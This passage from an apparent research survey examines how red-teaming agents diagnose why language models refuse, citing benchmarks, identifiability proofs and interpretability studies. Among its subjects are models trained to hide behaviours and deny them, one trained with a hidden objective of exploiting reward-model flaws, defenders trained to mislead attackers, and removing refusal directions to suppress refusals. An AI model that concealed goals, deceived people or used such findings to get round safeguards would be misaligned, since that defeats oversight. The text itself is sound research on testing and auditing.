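The figure for cloud incidents is high partly because they are short, and a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. The AgentRx columns combine the best results from different versions of the system. On the retail runs, for example, the version that reached 43% for steps reached only 44% for categories. A user of any single version would get slightly lower accuracy overall.

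The categories matter more for red-teaming, because they record why a run failed. In a third of the retail runs, the customer had not given enough information, but the two versions that Barke and colleagues broke down by category never identified this cause. GPT-5 without the list of violations tended to attribute the problem to a failure to follow instructions. A red-teaming agent could make a similar mistake by attributing many different refusals to one familiar cause, such as a keyword filter.

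Another mistake involved an actual safety block. An agent wrongly treated a PDF as downloaded and planned its next steps around the file. Much later, a content policy stopped one of its actions, and AgentRx named the block as the cause of the failure, even though the run had already gone wrong. SIR's analyser could easily make the same mistake.

Rerunning part of a failed run gives better evidence than reading the record, but it is hard to measure how much better. *CausalFlow* tests steps by replacing them, but it has no human labels to compare the suspected steps with. In three of its four benchmarks, a language model predicted the outcome of the changed run instead of carrying it out. The model that wrote the repairs was also given the correct answer to the task, although it was instructed not to use the answer directly. Withholding the answer lowered the score on one web-search benchmark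 by 21 percentage points. A red-teaming agent has no equivalent of this answer, because nobody tells it why the target refused.

### From puzzles to refusals

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the closest benchmark to a hidden-rule puzzle with a real language model as the black box. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator used ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations.

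A tool that had a second model write many varied prompts for the target raised this to as much as 58.0%. Access to the same ways of prompting, without the second model, made no difference. Poor questions were therefore a large part of the problem, as Yin and colleagues had found with simpler black boxes. But the investigator sometimes had the relevant evidence and still failed to form the right hypothesis. The gains also largely disappeared on the versions hardest to investigate. Hidden behaviours differ from refusals, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so these percentages don't predict how often an agent like Metis would diagnose a defence correctly.

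Refusals are also less reliable evidence than the replies in most puzzles. Geng and colleagues used black boxes that always gave the same correct output for a given input, so one contrary result was enough to reject a guess. A target model may refuse some questions by chance. Suppose it refuses 90% of questions that contain a trigger word and 5% of other questions. A single refusal of the egg-white question is then 18 times as likely if every violent verb is a trigger as it is if only "kill" is. If the target refuses 30% of other questions, the ratio falls to 3. An agent that is good at noise-free puzzles could therefore reject a correct diagnosis too quickly.

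*FALSIFYBENCH* provides some evidence about unreliable replies, because language models also judged whether the players' examples fitted the rule. Most of these judges were right 85% to 95% of the time, and their mistakes had no detectable effect on the players' success. However, Bertolazzi and colleagues checked only one test and one guess from each game, so they could have missed an effect.

A language model should find refusals easier to diagnose than an arbitrary rule about numbers, because it has probably read about keyword filters, safety training and system instructions and can start with plausible explanations. Such prior knowledge matters most when there is little data, and Metis has only five turns. GPT-4o's early lead over Bayesian inference suggests that a model can benefit from prior knowledge, but it can also mislead. Geng and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-4o's worst failures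 on the program task and found that in 17 it had read too much into the examples and produced an unnecessarily complicated rule. Metis may have made a similar mistake when it blamed a keyword filter for a refusal by Llama-3-8B, which may not have had one.

A red-teaming agent also chooses its questions with the goal of getting the target to answer, whereas a puzzle player gains only information from a "yes". If the agent's hypothesis is that "kill" triggers refusals, it will avoid the word, and every question it then asks is a negative test. If the hypothesis is too narrow, a refusal of one of these questions can reveal the mistake. The agent is therefore less likely to make the error that many of Wason's participants made.

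A red-teaming agent is more prone to overestimating what a defence blocks than to underestimating it. If the agent wrongly believes that every violent verb triggers a refusal, it will avoid all of them, the target will answer, and each success will seem to confirm the guess. To discover the mistake, the agent would have to ask about something like beating egg whites while expecting a refusal, and it has little reason to do so if it is rewarded only for getting answers. The agent can still succeed while avoiding more words than it needs to, but the wrong diagnosis could mislead a developer trying to stop a filter from refusing harmless questions. The developer might change how the filter treats every violent verb when only "kill" needed attention.

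## What replies cannot show about a defence's internal logic

A more capable agent would make fewer of these reasoning mistakes, but even an agent that made none could not answer some questions about a defence from replies alone. Suppose two products both refuse the question "How do I kill a frozen program?" One has an input filter that blocks the question and returns a fixed sentence. The other has no filter, but safety training has taught its model to reply with the same sentence. If the two products also respond identically to every other prompt, a tester cannot find out which one they are using by prompting it.

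In that case the kind of defence is not identifiable: replies could not single out one explanation even in unlimited quantity. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the two mechanisms, and let $D$ be a record of prompts $x_i$ and replies $y_i$, where each prompt includes any earlier messages in the conversation. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(m_1 \mid D)}{P(m_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(m_1)}{P(m_2)} \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, m_1)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, m_2)}.$$

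If each possible reply to any prompt has the same probability under both mechanisms, every fraction in the product is 1, and the tester ends with the odds they started with, whichever prompts they choose.

Real products seldom match this closely. A trained model usually varies the wording of its refusals, and a filter may respond faster. But a developer can remove both clues, for instance by having the model write the refusal whenever the filter blocks a prompt. An error code or a switch for the filter would settle the question because it gives the tester evidence beyond the reply.

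### More rules than any test can separate

A tester can more easily tell two mechanisms apart if they reply differently to some prompts, but finding one of those prompts is still difficult. Suppose refusal depends on only five yes-or-no features of a prompt, such as whether it contains "kill" or mentions a computer. Five features have $2^5 = 32$ combinations. A deterministic rule assigns "refuse" or "answer" to each combination, so there are $2^{32}$ possible rules.

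| Yes-or-no features | Distinct inputs | Possible deterministic rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | A number with 309 digits |
| 37 | About 137 billion | A number with about 41 billion digits |

Testing a new combination eliminates half of the remaining rules. After 20 of the 32 combinations have been tested, 4,096 rules still fit, one for each possible set of results on the other 12. Twelve more tests would identify the right rule. But Pan and colleagues recorded 37 features for each prompt, and testing every combination of 37 features at one per second would take about 4,400 years. Their 5,000 prompts covered at most one combination in 27 million.

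Testers need less data if they assume that most of these rules are implausible. If refusal depends on no more than two of the 37 features, only 6,736 rules are possible, and telling them all apart could take as few as 13 noise-free questions. The assumption, rather than the replies, then rules out most of the rules. Testers can refute the assumption from replies but never fully confirm it, because a third feature might matter only in a combination that nobody has tried.

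In 1956, Edward Moore proved a related result about sequential machines, which are devices whose output depends on an internal state that each input can change. He showed that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machines would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in another (Fields, 2012, *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*). An experimenter who knows nothing about a machine in advance can therefore never identify it among all possible sequential machines.

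The record of an experiment can establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but not a maximum. The proof is that the record contains only the changes of state that occurred during the experiment, which could be everything the machine can do or only part of what a larger machine can do.

For example, a target might answer the frozen-program question the first 50 times in a conversation and refuse it the 51st. A tester who stops at 50 will think the target always answers. A longer test would catch this target but miss one that changes after the test ends.

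Moore's theorem does not apply exactly to a language model. His machines are deterministic and can be any size, whereas a model's replies vary and it can process only a limited amount of text at once. If that limit is known, the number of possible conversations is finite and a tester could in principle try them all, but there are too many to try in practice. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive $10^{50}$ different prompts of just ten tokens. The product around the model may also store information that starting a new conversation does not clear, such as how many of an account's earlier questions it refused.

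### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

A target's refusal often includes a reason, such as a rule against violent content. The same system produces both the refusal and the reason, so the reason is another output to explain rather than an independent report. The tester still has to infer the rule.

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) examine the worst case, in which the explanation is a deliberate lie. They compare an online service with a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames something else, such as their white shoes. The person turned away can check that their shoes are white and that the explanation fits the decision, but not whether the bouncer applies the same rule to everybody.

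In the formal version, a service makes a yes-or-no decision about each input. It uses some legitimate features and some that the provider wants to hide. The user sees the decision and an explanation, which must describe the user's input correctly and agree with the decision. The user doesn't trust the provider and can't look inside the service.

A dishonest provider can meet these conditions every time, so a single explanation is not enough to detect a lie. The provider makes the real decision first, then constructs a second rule that uses only legitimate features and gives the same answer for this user, and explains that rule instead. Half of all rules based on legitimate features will work, because each has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two agrees with the decision this user received.

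Comparing several queries can reveal that a service uses a hidden feature. If a bouncer admits only one of two people wearing white shoes, the shoes cannot be the whole reason. Any two inputs with the same legitimate features but different decisions prove that a hidden feature matters. Le Merrer and Trédan show that every service that uses hidden features has at least one such pair. Searching all possible inputs would find it, but most modern systems have far too many to search.

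To estimate how long a partial search might take, researchers trained 30 small neural networks to judge the credit risk of bank customers from 24 features. They treated four features as hidden: employment, sex and status, age, and whether the customer was a foreigner. They then replaced these features in 50 customers with those of the other customers in the group. Replacing all four changed 4.25% of the decisions, and replacing one changed between 0.27% and 2.27%, depending on the feature.

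According to the paper, a user who wants 99% confidence would need to test 160 pairs when changing all four features and up to 2,555 when changing one. These numbers seem to be for 99.9% confidence, since the same rates give about 107 and 1,700 pairs at 99%. Either way, a user who finds no contradiction has only shown that contradictions are probably rare.

A tester can look for similar contradictions in refusals. Suppose a target refuses "How do I kill a Python process?", citing a rule against violence, but answers "How do I kill a Java process?" Neither question is about violence, so the cited rule doesn't explain why the target treated them differently. The tester has to run both several times to allow for chance, and has to guess which features to vary, whereas the credit example had a short list of them. Le Merrer and Trédan add that a provider can limit how many queries a user makes,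 which would stop the search early.

The argument requires only that a model's explanation can differ from the cause of its decision, which can happen without dishonesty. A language model can give a particular reason because its training examples paired that reason with that kind of refusal. In the Llama 2 cases described earlier, the model refused instructions even though its activations for them fell on the harmless side. If it had called such an instruction harmful, that explanation would have conflicted with the measurement.

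Reasoning text might be better evidence, because the model writes it before the answer and it can affect that answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) measured this effect in four open models. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, a model wrote five reasoning texts and then five answers from each text. An automated scorer rated how fully each answer complied, from 0 to 1. In all four models, answers that followed the same reasoning text varied less than answers that shared only the prompt. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning text almost completely determined whether the model refused.

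This is good evidence that the text influences the refusal, but text can influence a refusal without stating the real reason for it. For one harmful request, Yamaguchi and colleagues had a small model continue from several opening sentences, 15 times each. Two of the sentences described the request in nearly the same words, yet the average score was 0.98 after one and 0.00 after the other. Someone summarising the two sentences would probably describe both the same way and miss whatever caused the difference.

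The opening sentences had broadly similar effects on a second model that had learned from the same larger model, so the effects are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the request was not typical, because the researchers had selected prompts whose outcomes varied widely and depended heavily on the reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome on such prompts usually settled gradually over the whole text.

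When the same prompt sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer, a rule based only on the prompt can at best predict how often each happens, not which one a given attempt will get. A tester who cannot see the model's reasoning will treat the remaining variation as chance, even though much of it comes from a reasoning step that the provider could have shown.

### A defence that misleads the tester

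Developers could also train a defence to give attackers false beliefs. In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) did this in simulated conversations about private facts. An attacking model tries to find out something a defending model knows, such as which division, department and team of a company an invented employee works in. In the scenarios the researchers call hard, about two-thirds of the test set, the attacker already knows part of the answer and can use it to catch a lie.

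The attacker keeps a written record of its beliefs and a score for how far it trusts the defender. It ends the conversation when it thinks it has the answer or when its trust runs out. The defender succeeds if the attacker leaves confident in a false answer and has learned nothing true. Nobody tells the defender what the attacker knows, so the defender has to infer it from the attacker's questions. If the attacker knows the employee's division, for instance, a false answer has to name a team within it.

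The table gives the share of conversations in which the defender fooled the attacker. Except in the last row, all the defenders ran on Qwen3-14B, a small open model.

| Defender | Hard scenarios | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses sensitive questions | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Gives false answers without considering the attacker's beliefs | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Has instructions to estimate the attacker's beliefs and mislead it | 13.2% | 36.0% |
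| Same instructions, trained to fool the attacker | 34.4% | 46.7% |
| Same instructions, trained to estimate what the attacker knows | 40.6% | 43.6% |
| Same instructions, trained to do both | 42.4% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with the same instructions, no extra training | 34.4% | 57.8% |

Rewarding the defender only for correctly estimating what the attacker already knew tripled its success in hard scenarios. Adding a reward for fooling the attacker made little further difference in those scenarios, and the remaining gap of 1.8 points is within the variation between training runs.

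A red-teaming agent that meets such a defence may record a false success. If the target gives a plausible but wrong answer and the judge can't check it, the attempt counts towards the ASR, and the agent's latest diagnosis appears to be right. A refusal is at least recognisable as a failed attempt. The agent can guard against false successes by asking questions whose answers it already knows, or by asking for the same information in several ways. When Xiao and colleagues used an attacker that re-asked its questions from different angles, the defender trained to do both fooled it in 31.2% of hard scenarios, down from 42.4%.

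The tester can check some answers directly. For example, if the target explains how to close a frozen program, the tester can try it. Checking is harder when the answer is a private fact or a long technical procedure.

The facts in these conversations were invented, and all the attackers ran on one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The defender could also assume that every user was hostile, whereas a real product would have to identify the attackers or give false answers to honest people. The results show that a model can learn to steer an attacker's beliefs, but not that commercial products do so.

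### What researchers find inside the model

Researchers who can read and change a model's activations or weights can test claims about mechanisms directly. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction, or pattern across a model's activations, strongly influenced refusal in every model they studied. According to the summary in *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), removing the direction suppressed refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

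These interventions show that the direction affects refusal, but not which computations produce the pattern or what in the prompt triggers them. According to Zong and colleagues, a later paper by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) argues that refusal involves a range of directions with a more complex geometry.

A single direction explains even less of refusal in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing such a direction reduced refusals less reliably than in models without reasoning. Removing it also typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, so the direction was not specific to refusal.

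Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for smaller components in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then searched for sets of features whose removal turned a refusal into an answer. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen active features. This changed the outcome for no prompts on Llama and five on Gemma.

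Many of the features that Prakash and colleagues identified were inactive when the model refused (77 of 110 on Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 on Gemma). These seemed to play no part, so the researchers tried removing only the active features. On Llama, this ended the refusal on 372 of 861 prompts, compared with roughly 600 when they removed all the features. On Gemma, the number fell from roughly 280 to 103. The researchers conclude that the inactive features are backups that switch on when the others are gone, as 74% of the backups they examined on Llama did.

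An outside tester could easily miss such backups, because the model refuses with or without them as long as its main features work. Two models, one with backups and one without, could therefore give identical replies to every prompt that leaves the backups inactive. A developer who weakened the main features would notice the difference, because only the model with backups would still refuse.

The features are also hard to put into words. Automatically generated descriptions linked some of them to harm and violence, but most to programming and punctuation. Prakash and colleagues then recorded which kinds of harmful request activated each Llama feature and asked three people to judge, from the feature's description and example texts, which kinds those were. The majority's choice matched the record for only 13.42% of the features.

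The method may partly explain the poor match. The descriptions could be wrong, and Prakash and colleagues suggest that a larger autoencoder might separate the features more clearly. They also cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Even with full access to the same model, two researchers could therefore describe its refusals in terms of mostly different features.

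Zong and colleagues changed weights instead of activations. They took two pairs of open models, each with one safety-trained model and one without safety training, and copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other. For each pair, they tested the resulting hybrids on 90 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model had refused and the other had answered.

Copying the attention weights, which control how a model combines information from different parts of the text, produced 17 refusals in one pair and 5 in the other. Copying the weights of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position in the text separately, produced 63 and 42, respectively. When the researchers added the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, each time choosing the block that helped most, they picked layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches.

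The effects were not additive. In five of the six searches, adding another block sometimes reduced the number of refusals. In the pair with 63 refusals, copying all the MLP weights also made the hybrid refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts, while copying the attention weights caused no such refusals.

This experiment shows that MLP weights can carry much of the refusal behaviour from one model to another, but not that layers 8 to 11 determine whether the model refuses, because the copied weights worked together with all the others in the receiving model. In one pair, only the safety-trained model had started from a version trained to follow instructions, so some of the copied weights may have carried a general ability to respond to requests.

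A verbal rule can accurately predict how a model's defence behaves without describing how it works. A simple comparison is the rule "the kettle switches off when the water boils", which holds for most kettles but leaves out the mechanism, in which steam heats a metal strip that bends and opens the switch. The rule fails if someone leaves the lid open, because the steam escapes and the kettle keeps boiling. Similarly, "the target refuses questions with violent verbs" might predict nearly every reply, although the refusals depend on hundreds of features, some of them backups and many with no obvious connection to violence. The rule could fail on an unusual prompt for reasons that can be found only by examining the model's internals.

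### Audits with and without internal access

Researchers can also measure what replies leave out by planting a behaviour in a model and comparing how well auditors find it with different kinds of access. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the models that score answers during training. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what its objective was. All three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read replies, did not.

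This fits the idea that replies reveal less, but there were only four teams, and they may have differed in skill. The successful teams also had the training data, which may have helped them more than the weights did.

In the AuditBench experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, however, the investigator did best with the prompt-writing tool described earlier, although tools that looked inside the target sometimes helped. Access to the target's internals is useful only if the investigator can interpret them, and a language model may find replies easier to interpret than activations.

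In both audits, the goal was to find out what a model had learned to do, which is easier than finding out how the model does it. An auditor can discover from a model's replies that it flatters its users, even if the auditor knows nothing about the computation that produces the flattery.

### Predicting and repairing without the mechanism

For many purposes, a tester doesn't need to know a defence's mechanism. Fields points out that Moore's theorem still allows anyone to build a model of a system from observations and use it to design new experiments. The theorem only removes the justification for assuming that the model is complete.

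If two mechanisms would always give the same replies, a tester can predict those replies without knowing which one the model uses. The tester can measure a diagnosis's accuracy by using it to predict replies to new questions, such as 100 drawn at random from those that users ask. If the diagnosis's true error rate were $\varepsilon$, the chance of it getting all 100 right would be $(1-\varepsilon)^{100}$, which falls below 5% once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 3%. If it does get them all right, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that it is wrong about no more than 3% of such questions. This doesn't extend to other kinds of question, including any that an attacker picks because they are unusual.

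Repair requires some knowledge of the system, but the developer may already have it. An outside tester might report that the word "kill" makes the target refuse harmless questions about software. The developer can then check the logs to see whether the filter or the model refused. If it was the filter, they can change its word list, and if it was the model, they can add suitable examples to its training. Neither repair requires knowing which features inside the network respond to "kill". The developer can resend the questions to see whether the repair worked, and send some harmful ones to check that the target still refuses them. AHA's patches also stopped many attacks, though their success doesn't establish that every diagnosis behind them was correct.

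The mechanism matters when something inside the system changes. In the example of two products with identical replies, editing a word list would fix one but not the other, which has no list. An update to the model could also change one product's refusals without affecting the other's. A tester who relies on replies cannot predict these differences, and so has to recheck the diagnosis after each change.

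Only one of the three possible diagnostic claims, the one about an input-level cause, can rest on replies alone. It still requires controlled comparisons, and it must be limited to the kinds of prompt and the version of the target that were tested. A claim about the kind of defence needs evidence from outside the replies. Replies can rule out a proposed internal mechanism that would have produced different ones, but they cannot show which of the remaining mechanisms the target uses.
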